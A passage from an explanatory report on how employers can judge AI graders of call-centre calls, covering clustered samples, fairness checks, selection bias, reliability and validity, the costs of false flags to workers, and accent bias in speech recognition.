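The within-agent correlation measures how similar the AI's results are on calls by the same agent. It is 0 if a mistake on one call makes mistakes on the agent's other calls no more likely, and 1 if the AI is either right on all of an agent's calls or wrong on all of them. With ten calls per agent and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 50 calls give about as much information as 50 / 2.8, or about 18, independent ones.

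| How the 50 calls are spread | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 agents, one call each | 1.0 | 50 |
| 25 agents, two calls each | 1.2 | 42 |
| 10 agents, five calls each | 1.8 | 28 |
| 5 agents, ten calls each | 2.8 | 18 |

With 18 effective cases, 90 per cent agreement has an interval from about 68 to 97 per cent, compared with 79 to 96 in the naive calculation. Even this is too narrow, according to Anglin's simulations of texts by the same authors. The calculation also has to allow for the small number of people, commonly by replacing the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number, which is 2.78 for five agents. The interval then runs from about 58 to 98 per cent, so the employer has learned very little.

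Grading more calls from the same five agents barely helps. If the correlation between calls from the same agent is 0.2, even thousands of calls are worth no more than 25 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models, where a score's precision depends on the number of sources the questions come from as well as the number of questions.

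The 0.2 is an assumption, and a smaller correlation would matter less. At 0.05, the 50 calls would give about as much information as 34 independent ones. But an employer can hardly measure the correlation in a small trial. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate it well enough for planning the main trial. The employer can avoid most of the problem, without checking more calls, by taking one call from each of 50 agents.

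### Comparing groups of workers

An employer may also want to know whether the AI treats different groups of workers alike, such as native and non-native English speakers. Finding out takes far more data than estimating one overall rate.

Suppose the AI wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant calls by non-native speakers and 5 per cent of those by native speakers. Researchers often aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Here, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, that takes about 430 compliant calls from each group, or nearly 900 human-graded calls in all. With 25 compliant calls from each group, a check would find the difference less than 10 per cent of the time. A small fairness check will therefore most likely find "no significant difference", whether or not the grader is fair. Showing that two groups' rates are close enough requires a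 different method, called equivalence testing.

Clustering increases the required sample further. If each agent contributes ten calls and the within-agent correlation is 0.2, each group needs about 1,200 calls from 120 agents, instead of 430 calls. The two groups together would need 240 agents, but the call centre in the running example has only 200.

Researchers can look for some kinds of bias without so many human grades. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the agent's name or how formally the agent spoke. They had 18 AI models grade both versions. Depending on the model, between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of the yes-or-no verdicts changed. Changing a name to suggest a different ethnicity reversed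 about 6 per cent of verdicts on average, and adding turns of phrase to match the new name raised that to nearly 10 per cent.

These figures don't show that any group was disadvantaged, because they count changes in both directions, and some verdicts would probably change if the AI graded the same transcript again. The method also can't detect errors in the transcript itself, such as when software mistranscribes accented speech. But the researchers, who work for the call-centre software company Observe.AI, also found that the fairest models were not always the most accurate, so a good result on agreement doesn't show that a model is fair.

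Employers who use AI scores to compare teams can also find differences that don't exist. In a demonstration Arawjo describes, an AI judge had "substantial agreement" with human graders but produced a difference between conditions that looked highly significant and was entirely false. The usual precautions, including two human graders and a separate validation set, didn't prevent it. If an AI slightly favours one team's way of speaking, grading more calls makes the false difference look more convincing. Statistical corrections exist, but they need human grades of calls from the comparison itself.

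### Hand-picked calls

A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from how the calls were chosen. Suppose half of all violations are blatant and half are subtle, and the AI catches 98 per cent of the blatant ones and 50 per cent of the subtle ones. Its true catch rate is 74 per cent. If a manager picks violations that everyone remembers, they will mostly be blatant. A sample of 1,000 blatant violations would give the employer a narrow confidence interval, from 97 to 99 per cent, that is far above the true rate.

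UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that when researchers choose sick and healthy people separately to evaluate a diagnostic test, they tend to get clearer cases than doctors see in practice. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Hyperbound's suggestion to try a form on a great call, an average one and a poor one has the same weakness if anyone treats the result as a measure of accuracy.

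The size of the effect is uncertain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* compares 487 evaluations of medical tests by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher when a test separates sick from healthy people better. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, the ratio was 4.9 times as high as in other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so chance could explain the difference. Studies that didn't take patients in the order they arrived had ratios about 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1. Studies still often compare known patients with healthy volunteers. In *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer*, a review of cancer tests, 8 of 17 accuracy studies had a high risk of bias from how they selected patients, almost always for this reason.

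Choosing equal numbers of good and bad calls also distorts how reliable a flag appears, even if the calls within each group are typical. With 25 violations and 25 compliant calls, the AI in the running example would catch about 22 or 23 violations and wrongly flag two or three compliant calls. About 90 per cent of its flags would then be correct, compared with 27 per cent on the call centre's real mix of calls.

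Hand-picking cases can also make an AI grader look worse than it is. If a manager tests it mainly on calls that supervisors have argued about, its grades will differ from the reference grades more often than they would on ordinary calls.

### What a small check can still do

The defenders are still right about bad graders, because rejecting a grader takes far less evidence than approving one. If the AI agrees with the reference grade on only 14 of 20 calls, the interval for its true agreement rate runs from 48 to 85 per cent. That range is wide, but the employer can be fairly sure the rate is below 90 per cent and can stop checking.

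Medicine relies on small samples in a similar way. Carter and Woolson discuss a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive a protective treatment alongside the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 31 per cent. Seven patients are enough to decide whether the treatment deserves a proper trial, but not enough to justify prescribing it widely. Carter and Woolson also warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm.

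An employer could treat a spot check of 20 or 50 calls in the same way, as a reason to continue with a cautious trial. For common criteria, such as whether the agent greeted the customer, this is often all the employer needs. For rare violations, a spot check is limited even in its ability to rule out a bad grader, because the sample has to contain some violations. Missing two violations out of two is strong evidence against an AI, since a grader that catches 90 per cent of violations would miss both only 1 per cent of the time. But about 40 per cent of random 50-call samples contain fewer than two violations, and in the 13 per cent that contain none, a grader that passes everyone gets a perfect score.

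## The case that matching human graders is the wrong test

The calculations in the last section treated the human grade as correct and estimated how many calls an employer must check to measure the AI grader's agreement with it. Measurement specialists in education and work psychology doubt that human grades can be treated as correct. They also doubt that a correct grade is enough to justify a decision about someone's pay. In their view, checking 5,000 calls instead of 50 measures agreement more precisely but doesn't address either problem.

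### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same conduct agree. Validity is how far the evidence supports treating a grade as a measure of the conduct in question and using it for a given decision. Suppose an employer wants to know how clearly agents explain fees, and two supervisors grade each explanation by counting its words. Their grades will match, so they are reliable, but they are not valid measures of clarity because a long explanation can be confusing.

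AI graders can give the same text the same grade almost every time and still disagree with human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small AI models grade 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 per cent. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation between any two of the people was 0.97, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low figures. Both models are old and small, and current ones would probably do better. But an employer who has an AI regrade some calls and gets the same scores has still learned very little about whether the scores are right.

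An AI grader can also agree with human graders and still reward the wrong thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves, shows this with simulated data. Its example score met every conventional benchmark for agreement but rewarded longer answers. This can easily happen when the good answers in a sample also tend to be long. Workers who know this can raise their scores by talking more, much as some police officers adjusted their wording to meet Truleo's criteria.

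### From a recording to a decision

In 1992 the measurement specialist Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument. Anyone who acts on a score makes a series of inferences, from what a person did to a decision about that person, and each inference needs its own evidence. Kane's later work names the steps scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Kane was writing about tests, but the steps fit a call-centre grade well. Take an employer that grades agents on empathy and cuts the bonuses of those with low averages:

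| Step | What the employer assumes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The grade for this call follows from the criterion | The transcript has errors, or the grader misreads a joke |
| Generalisation | The graded calls show how the agent usually behaves | The agent spent the month on complaints |
| Extrapolation | A high grade means that the agent treats customers with empathy | Agents recite "I'm sorry" without listening |
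| Decision | Tying bonuses to the grade is fair and does more good than harm | Agents rush or avoid upset customers to protect their scores |

A spot check tests only the scoring step, and only as far as the human graders are right. Even if the AI matched the supervisors on every call, the bonus scheme could still fail at any later step. Grading every call helps with generalisation, but not with extrapolation or the decision.

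The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, similarly attach validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. So evidence that supports using a grade for coaching doesn't automatically support using it for dismissal. The 2014 revision gave fuller treatment to workplace tests, according to *Testing Standards* from the National Council on Measurement in Education, one of the three bodies. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology applies the same reasoning to hiring and promotion in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which call for evidence that scores relate to the work.

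If a low quality score costs an agent a bonus, the reasons for wanting evidence are the same as they would be for a test, even though an employer might object that the score is not a test.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out what the *Standards* would require when a language model grades written or spoken answers. They work for ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE graduate admissions test. Their list includes agreement with human raters, a documented link between the grading criteria and the quality they are meant to capture, expert review of answers at every score level, and correlations with outside measures. They also want comparisons between groups of people and a study of the consequences, including effects on morale.

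They ask for more evidence for language models than for older scoring software, because nobody can easily explain how a language model arrives at a particular score. Experts built the older software from features they had chosen, such as grammar or the length of pauses, and could inspect how much each one counted.

### How human error limits agreement

Supervisors don't always agree with each other, and their inconsistency limits how well any grader can match them. For numerical scores, the relationship is

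correlation with one human = correlation with the true score × √(correlation between two humans)

This assumes that the errors of different graders are unrelated. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) used it to evaluate software that scored a writing task in an English test for schoolchildren. Two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.823. The square root of 0.823 is about 0.91, so even a perfect grader's scores would have had a correlation of only about 0.91 with a single rater's. The software came very close to that limit. After correcting for the raters' inconsistency, its estimated correlation with the true score was 0.993.

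The raters in that study scored a short description of a picture from 0 to 2, which is probably easier than grading empathy. If two supervisors' scores correlate at only 0.5, the limit falls to 0.71, and an employer who requires a correlation of 0.8 would reject a perfect grader.

By this formula, an AI that matches human graders is about as error-prone as one more human, which may be a low standard. Suppose the AI's correlation with a supervisor is 0.5, the same as between two supervisors. Its correlation with the true score is then 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.71, the same as a single supervisor's.

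However, the "true score" in this formula is only the average of the scores that human raters would give. Averaging removes individual raters' quirks but not the mistakes they share. If every supervisor mistakes fluent English for competence, the average score will include that mistake, and an AI grader that reproduces the average exactly will get a perfect corrected correlation.

For yes-or-no grades, a count of agreements can't show which side is wrong either. In the running example, the AI and the human graders disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 calls. The example assumed that the humans were always right, which made 960 of those disagreements false flags. If the AI was always right instead, agents misled customers on 1,320 calls and the humans caught only 360 of them. Agreement is still 90 per cent and kappa is still 0.38. To find out which graders are right, someone has to compare what the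 agents said about fees with the actual fees.

### One observer, many lessons

Education researchers have studied human inconsistency closely because American school districts use classroom observations to make decisions about teachers. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012) complain in *When rater reliability is not enough* that people tend to discuss observation scores as if only a teacher's "true" quality affected them. But a score also depends on who was watching and which lesson they saw.

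Generalizability theory separates these influences. Researchers have several observers score several lessons by each teacher, then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They can use these estimates to predict how reliable a rating would be with more observers or more lessons. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this approach with classical test theory, which lumps all error together.

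Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, did this for the Measures of Effective Teaching project, a large study funded by the Gates Foundation. They had 129 school administrators and teachers give more than 3,000 scores to videos of lessons by 67 teachers. They looked for combinations of observers and lessons with a reliability of at least 0.65, where reliability means the share of the variation in ratings that reflects lasting differences between teachers.

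| What the rating is based on | Reliability |
|---|---:|
| One lesson, scored by one administrator | 0.51 |
| Two lessons, both scored by the same administrator | 0.58 |
| Two lessons, each scored by a different administrator | 0.67 |

Adding a second observer helped more than twice as much as adding a second lesson with the same observer. A simple model explains this by attributing about 0.51 of the variation in single scores to the teachers and the other 0.49 to error. Some of the error comes from the lesson, because teachers have good and bad days, and the rest comes from the observer's particular view of that teacher.

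reliability = teacher / (teacher + observer error / number of observers + lesson error / number of lessons)

The figures in the table fit an observer error of about 0.25 and a lesson error of about 0.24. With one observer and two lessons, for example, reliability is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.25 + 0.12), or 0.58. If the same observer watches more lessons, the lesson error shrinks towards zero but the observer error stays at 0.25, so reliability can never exceed 0.51 / 0.76, or 0.67. In this model, an administrator who watched every lesson all year would produce a rating no more reliable than one from two administrators who each watched one lesson.

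Like that administrator, an AI that grades every call can consistently misjudge one agent, for example by reading a blunt but helpful manner as rudeness, and grading more calls won't correct the error. The size of this error in AI graders is an open question, and it may be smaller than for school administrators, who often know the teachers personally. But a spot check won't reveal it unless the check includes several calls from the same agent and human graders who don't misjudge the agent in the same way.

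The MET project concluded that an accurate observation rating requires at least two lessons, each scored by a different certified observer. An employer could try something similar by having several AI models grade each call. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, scores from repeated runs of one model with one set of instructions had a reliability of 0.93. This fell to 0.74 once the analysis also counted the choice of model and instructions as sources of error. Spreading the grading over different models and instructions raised reliability a lot, but running the same model more often barely raised it. The gain may be smaller with real models, because different models can make the same mistakes.

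### When the human graders are the wrong target

Even a dependable rating may have little to do with what the employer wants. In *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, an independent review of the MET project's second report, Guarino and Stacy (2012) note that the project's observation scores were only weakly related to value-added measures. These measures estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned compared with what their earlier results would predict. The relationship was positive, so the observers weren't simply wrong about good teaching. But even if software had copied the observers perfectly, its scores would have been little help in identifying the teachers whose pupils learned most.

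Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested 16 AI models against both standards. The models rated seven aspects of teaching and learning from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons in four American school districts. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video, and value-added measures were available for the teachers. For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether a model's ranking matched the experts' ranking and whether it matched the ranking by pupils' learning gains.

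The models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track learning better, and many tracked it worse. The models' ratings were also closer to each other than to the experts', which suggests that they reflected a common standard of good teaching that differed from the experts'. Combining models made the ratings track learning worse in many cases, even when the researchers counted only the lessons on which three models agreed. Trying other models or instructions would not have helped much, since the choice of model and instructions reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error.

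These results call for some caution because value-added measures are noisy and cover a teacher's work over a whole year, while each model read part of a single lesson. The models also couldn't see the classroom, as the experts could, and some were as old as the GPT-3.5 generation. Still, an employer who chose among these models by their agreement with experts could easily have picked one that was worse at identifying effective teachers.

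In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) questioned more directly whether human graders are the right standard. Three trained people and five AI models labeled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. They labeled what each message was about and could choose several labels from a list of 72. Agreement between two graders was the number of labels they had in common divided by the number that either had used. If one grader chose "grading" and "feedback" and the other chose only "grading", agreement was 0.5.

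Agreement averaged 0.52 between two humans but only 0.30 between a human and an AI. By the usual standard, the AI models did clearly worse. The researchers then showed an independent education expert pairs of label sets for the same message, without revealing who produced them. In 515 comparisons between a human and an AI, the expert preferred the human's labels 51.5 per cent of the time and the AI's 48.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human share was 47 to 56 per cent, so any overall advantage for the humans was probably small.

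The expert distinguished between the models, preferring Claude Opus 4.8 to the humans 59 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37 per cent. The even split therefore reflects a mix of better and worse models rather than random choice, and a different selection of models would have changed it.

The results for individual labels are more informative. For cases where only one side had applied a label, the researchers calculated how often the expert endorsed it:

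| Label | Endorsed when a human applied it | Endorsed when an AI applied it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading and writing skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Support tailored to different levels | 86% | 27% |
| Creating end-of-unit tests | 75% | 21% |

For reading and writing skills, the humans' agreement with each other was 0.48, almost as high as their overall agreement. Yet the expert endorsed the AI models' use of the label twice as often as the humans' use. The humans seem to have shared too narrow an idea of what the label covered, and adding graders trained in the same way would not have exposed this. For the last two labels, the humans were right much more often than the AI models, and replacing them with AI would have done harm.

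The study used only one expert, and the typical label had just 18 disputed cases, so some of these results might have reversed with a different expert. Labelling the topic of a message is also different from judging a worker's conduct. Still, the study shows that low agreement with humans does not prove an AI grader is bad, and that human labels can be a poor yardstick even when the humans largely agree with each other. The expert's view is a human judgement too, but the expert reviewed the disputed cases without favouring either side, while an ordinary spot check counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake.

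### How testing organisations accept automated scores

Testing organisations have used software to score essays for decades, and they require more of it than agreement with human raters. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by three ETS researchers (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), is the classic statement of their approach. It requires five kinds of evidence: that the software suits the purpose of the test, that it agrees with human raters, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that its scores are consistent across different tasks and versions of the test, and that the consequences of using it are acceptable for test takers overall and for groups of them.

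Its best-known thresholds concern agreement:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between software and a human | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with the weighted kappa between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between average software and human scores | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within a group of test takers | Less than 0.10 standard deviations |

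The usual weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The second requirement stops software from passing if humans agree with each other much more closely than the software agrees with them. If two humans reach 0.85, software that reaches 0.72 clears the first threshold but fails the second. Comparing average scores can reveal software that is consistently harsh or generous, which kappa may not show clearly.

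Weighted and ordinary kappa are the same for yes-or-no grades, so the AI in the running example, with a kappa of 0.38, would fail badly.

These thresholds are still in use. Casabianca and colleagues described them in 2023 as common practice, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on automated scoring of the state's school tests, uses exact agreement, weighted kappa and standardised differences in averages. But the thresholds are rules of thumb. The figure of 0.70 was chosen because a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the choice of half isn't based on anything about essays or students.

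Software can also pass the test of matching human graders and still perform poorly on another measure. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the software had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average score as the human graders. By their calculation, it predicted the true score only 25 per cent better than giving everyone the average would. This newer measure accounts for inconsistent human raters, but it needs some answers with two human grades, and it has no accepted pass mark yet.

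How much a bad score matters depends on what else goes into the result. In a simulation, the same researchers added random errors to the software's scores for one question until weighted kappa fell to 0.565. This changed the final performance level of about 3 per cent of test takers on the full 32-question test, and about 10 per cent on a 16-question version. One unreliable criterion among Co-op's 50 may hardly affect a call's total, unless the employer allows that criterion to set the whole score to zero.

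The thresholds also assume better human grades than many workplaces have. ETS trains its essay raters, certifies them before they begin and monitors them while they work. Its guide *Foundations of Observation* (2016) covers training classroom observers on examples that experts have already scored, then certifying them and continuing to monitor them. It also discusses familiarity bias, which can arise when observers know the teacher. A supervisor who checks 25 calls by a team they know may have had none of this training, and a kappa of 0.70 with that supervisor is weaker evidence than the same kappa with certified raters.

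### Human grades are what employers have

Defenders of spot checks can reply that employers need a usable standard now, and human grades are the only one available. No call centre has an independent record of how much empathy each agent showed. Customer surveys and repeat business also depend on prices, waiting times and much else besides the agent. The testing specialists rely on human grades too. Casabianca and colleagues call agreement with human ratings "the primary source of evidence" for software that predicts those ratings.

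Outcome studies are also hard to do well. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on an AI that scored written answers from applicants for leadership jobs. Its scores correlated at 0.63 with those of human assessors. For a real-world outcome, the researchers used a group of 80 leaders at a manufacturing company. With 80 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.49, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good. Most employers couldn't assemble even that much evidence before launch. According to *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, a guide for personnel managers, organisations often lack the expertise to vet AI tools and just trust the vendor. Without a spot check, these organisations may realistically do no check at all.

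Careful human grading can also produce a good yardstick. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six studies of machine learning in hiring. In one, two trained experts independently rated each applicant's answer for customer service skills, using a five-point scale that described the behaviour at different levels. If their ratings differed by more than one point, they met to discuss the answer. Across the studies that scored applicants' answers, the software was as accurate and reliable as human judges, and it often improved predictions of outcomes employers care about. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell or use such tools. Even so, their results show that software trained to imitate people can produce useful scores, provided someone also checks the scores against something other than the people it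 imitates.

The reply is persuasive about where to start. It also shows a weakness in using the specialists' objection against AI in particular, because supervisors' grades need validating as much as the AI's do. If supervisors' grades are a poor measure of how customers are treated, going back to manual review won't fix the bonus scheme.

Human grades can be wrong even when there is nothing better to compare the AI's grades with, and for some criteria there is something better. An employer can check a statement about fees against the price list and a long silence against the recording. For empathy or tone, agreement with supervisors is evidence only that the AI grades calls roughly as they would. That is enough for choosing which calls a supervisor should hear. An employer who cuts an agent's bonus for lacking empathy also has to show that the supervisors' own grades are accurate enough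 to justify the cut.

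## The case that workers bear the cost of wrong grades

Even a grader that measures the right thing makes mistakes. Unions, worker advocates and some researchers argue that the acceptable number of mistakes depends on who is harmed by them. When an AI wrongly marks a worker down, the employer may lose very little, while the worker can lose a bonus or a job. On this view, judging whether a grader is accurate enough requires knowing what the employer will do with the grades.

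The Communication Workers Union, which has members in British telecoms and finance call centres, doesn't trust employers to weigh these costs fairly. In *T&FS*, its page on AI in telecoms and financial services, the union says that employers left to themselves will design and use the technology purely for their own benefit.

### Five false flags a month

In the running example, the AI's grades match those of perfect human graders on 90 per cent of calls, but only about 27 per cent of its flags are correct. It makes 960 false flags a month, an average of nearly five for each of the 200 agents.

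Precision is so much lower than agreement because compliant calls outnumber violations by 24 to one. The AI wrongly flags a tenth of the compliant calls, but a tenth of 9,600 is far more than nine tenths of 400. If agents broke the rule more often, the same AI would have a higher precision:

| Share of calls with a violation | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
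| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90% |
| 4% | 360 | 960 | 27% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |

So the better a workforce behaves, the less likely a given flag is to be correct. If the employer issued a warning for three flags in a month, about 89 per cent of its completely honest agents would receive one every month.

For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct while it still caught 360 violations, the AI could wrongly flag only about 0.4 per cent of compliant calls, instead of 10 per cent. It would then agree with perfect graders on 99.2 per cent of calls. A spot check of 50 calls can't establish a rate that high, because even if the check found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

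### When a flag justifies action

Whether 27 per cent is too low depends on the consequences of a flag. Let p be the chance that the flag is correct, C1 the cost of punishing a compliant worker and C2 the cost of missing a violation. If the employer acts on the flag, it punishes a compliant worker with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it ignores the flag, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

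(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2). The employer should therefore act only if

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If punishing a compliant worker does as much harm as missing a violation, a flag has to be more likely right than wrong to justify punishment. If it does nine times as much harm, the flag has to be at least 90 per cent likely to be right.

Suppose that an agent who has misled a customer will cost the company another £6,000 in refunds and compensation if nobody acts. Coaching stops one such agent in ten, so failing to coach one costs £600 on average. Coaching someone who did nothing wrong wastes £30 of staff time. Dismissing someone who did nothing wrong costs the worker £18,000 in lost earnings and the employer £2,000 to find and train a replacement. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for many other figures.

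| Decision | C1 | C2 | Act if p is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coaching | £30 | £600 | 5% |
| Dismissal, counting everyone's costs | £20,000 | £6,000 | 77% |
| Dismissal, counting only the employer's costs | £2,000 | £6,000 | 25% |

A flag with a 27 per cent chance of being right easily justifies coaching but falls far short of justifying dismissal. However, an employer who ignores the £18,000 cost to the worker would conclude that dismissal was justified, even though there is a 73 per cent chance that the agent did nothing wrong.

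An employer that counts only its own costs can also be too lenient. If most misled customers never complain, the company might bear only £1,000 of the £6,000. Its threshold for dismissal would then rise to 67 per cent, and its customers would bear the cost of the violations it ignored.

Tying bonuses to flags creates a worse incentive. If each flag takes £10 off an agent's bonus, the 960 false flags cost agents £9,600 a month, and the employer keeps the money. On paper, the employer gains from each false flag, so it has a financial incentive to make the deduction however unreliable the flag is. In practice, resentment, resignations and disputes give employers some reason to avoid false flags, but much less than agents have.

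The 27 per cent is an average over all flags, and some flags are much more certain than others. A supervisor who listens to the call can often tell whether a particular flag is correct. The rule is most worrying where grades take effect before anyone listens to the call.

### Errors that follow the same worker

Employers are more likely to count flags over several months than to dismiss someone over a single flag, and counting works well if the AI's mistakes are random. Agents in the running example take 600 calls a year. Someone who never misleads a customer gets about 60 flags, all of them false. Someone who misleads a tenth of customers gets about 108. Chance moves either total by no more than about 14 flags in 95 per cent of cases, so the employer can tell the two agents apart quite reliably, even though at least half of each agent's flags are false.

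Suppose the AI has trouble with one accent and wrongly flags 18 per cent of compliant calls by agents who have it. An agent with that accent who never misleads anyone gets about 108 flags a year, as many as the agent who misleads a tenth of customers.

The overall agreement rate would barely reveal the problem. If 20 of the 200 agents have the accent, agreement with perfect graders falls from 90 to 89.2 per cent. But if all 200 agents misled customers equally often and the employer ranked them by their flags after a year, those 20 would fill nearly all of the bottom 20 places.

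A dialect or the type of work could have the same effect. An agent who handles fee disputes talks about fees all day, so the AI has many more chances to misread a statement about fees than it does with an agent who books appointments.

### Under-rated surgeons

Some of the earliest direct evidence of uneven AI grading at work comes from surgery. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied an AI that watched videos of robotic prostate operations and graded surgeons' needle handling and needle driving as "low skill" or "high skill". They trained it on videos from the University of Southern California (USC) and also tried it at hospitals in Houston and Gronau, Germany.

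The team measured under-rating by the share of "low skill" grades that were correct, which is the equivalent of precision for flags. They compared surgeons who had done more than 100 robotic operations with those who had done fewer:

| Task and hospital | Less experienced surgeons | More experienced surgeons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Needle handling, USC | 71% | 75% |
| Needle driving, USC | 85% | 75% |
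| Needle driving, Houston | 57% | 80% |

At USC, low grades for needle driving were wrong more often for experienced surgeons. In Houston they were wrong more often for less experienced surgeons, 43 per cent of the time. A fairness check on one skill at one hospital would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged at the other.

Low grades for needle handling were also less reliable when the patient had a smaller prostate. In Gronau, 80 per cent of these grades were correct for smaller prostates and 93 per cent for larger ones. Surgeons often have little choice over which patients they operate on, just as call-centre agents can't choose their callers. The AI also over-rated some groups more than others, which matters to patients if hospitals use the grades to decide who may operate.

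Precision can differ between groups even if the AI judges their work equally well, because a low grade is more often wrong in a group that rarely performs badly, as in the running example. But the under-rating gap persisted when the team retrained the AI on equal numbers of high- and low-skill videos from novices and experts. A commentary on the study, *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications*, describes the AI as reliable at assessing surgical performance but biased, so good overall results hadn't ruled out a problem for particular groups.

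Kiyasseh and colleagues reduced the bias by training the AI to recognise the moments in a video that human experts considered important. For needle driving at USC, this made low grades up to 32 per cent more reliable for the worst-affected group. In one comparison the improvement was 19 per cent at USC but only 1 per cent in Gronau. Two other remedies reduced under-rating but made over-rating worse.

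### Speech and accent

Call-centre graders usually work from transcripts, so they inherit any mistakes that speech-recognition software makes. Researchers measure these with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares the word error rates of several systems on English recordings from a public collection called Common Voice:

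| Speech-recognition system | African accent | Indian accent | US accent | Canadian accent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whisper medium | 11.5% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 13.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Granite Speech 2B | 10.0% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 16.1% | 12.9% | 10.6% | 4.3% |

OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 made about five times as many errors transcribing speakers with Indian accents as it did transcribing Canadians. It was better than Whisper medium for American and Canadian speakers but clearly worse for Indian speakers. An employer who upgraded could therefore improve transcripts for most staff while making them worse for a minority.

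The size of the gap depends on the system as well as the group. In the same study, the larger Qwen3 system had an error rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers. For Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.2 and 9.4 per cent.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that error rates for minority accents sometimes rise by as much as 65 per cent from one generation of speech systems to the next. It therefore argues against counting on training with more speech to close such gaps, as some people expect it to.

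Some transcription errors don't affect the grade, because a language model can often guess the intended word from context and a garbled greeting is still recognisable. But if the software drops the "not" from "the fee is not refundable", the transcript shows an agent misleading a customer. A human grader who checks the AI's grade against the same transcript will make the same mistake.

Some newer models process sound directly instead of using transcripts, but they can then respond to the speaker's accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of people with different first languages and found that the models' answers varied with accent. The pattern recurred in a second set of recordings with 24 speakers, and largely the same models were the most biased. In that set, the effect was about four times as large when models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates. Reviewing candidates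 is closer to grading workers, so the advice results may overstate the risk.

These studies make it plausible that workers with some accents receive more false flags, but none of them counted false flags on workers' calls. The closest evidence is still the study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, in which irrelevant details changed some verdicts on call-centre transcripts.

They also found that giving the models information about an agent's past performance, such as earlier scores or coaching notes, changed up to 16.4 per cent of verdicts, the largest effect they tested. If a grader sees previous scores, one wrong grade could make the next more likely, whatever the worker's accent, and the errors would no longer average out. Employers can easily avoid this by keeping past scores from the grader. A way of speaking is harder to hide, and explicitly instructing the models to be fair helped only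 modestly.

### Pay in British call centres

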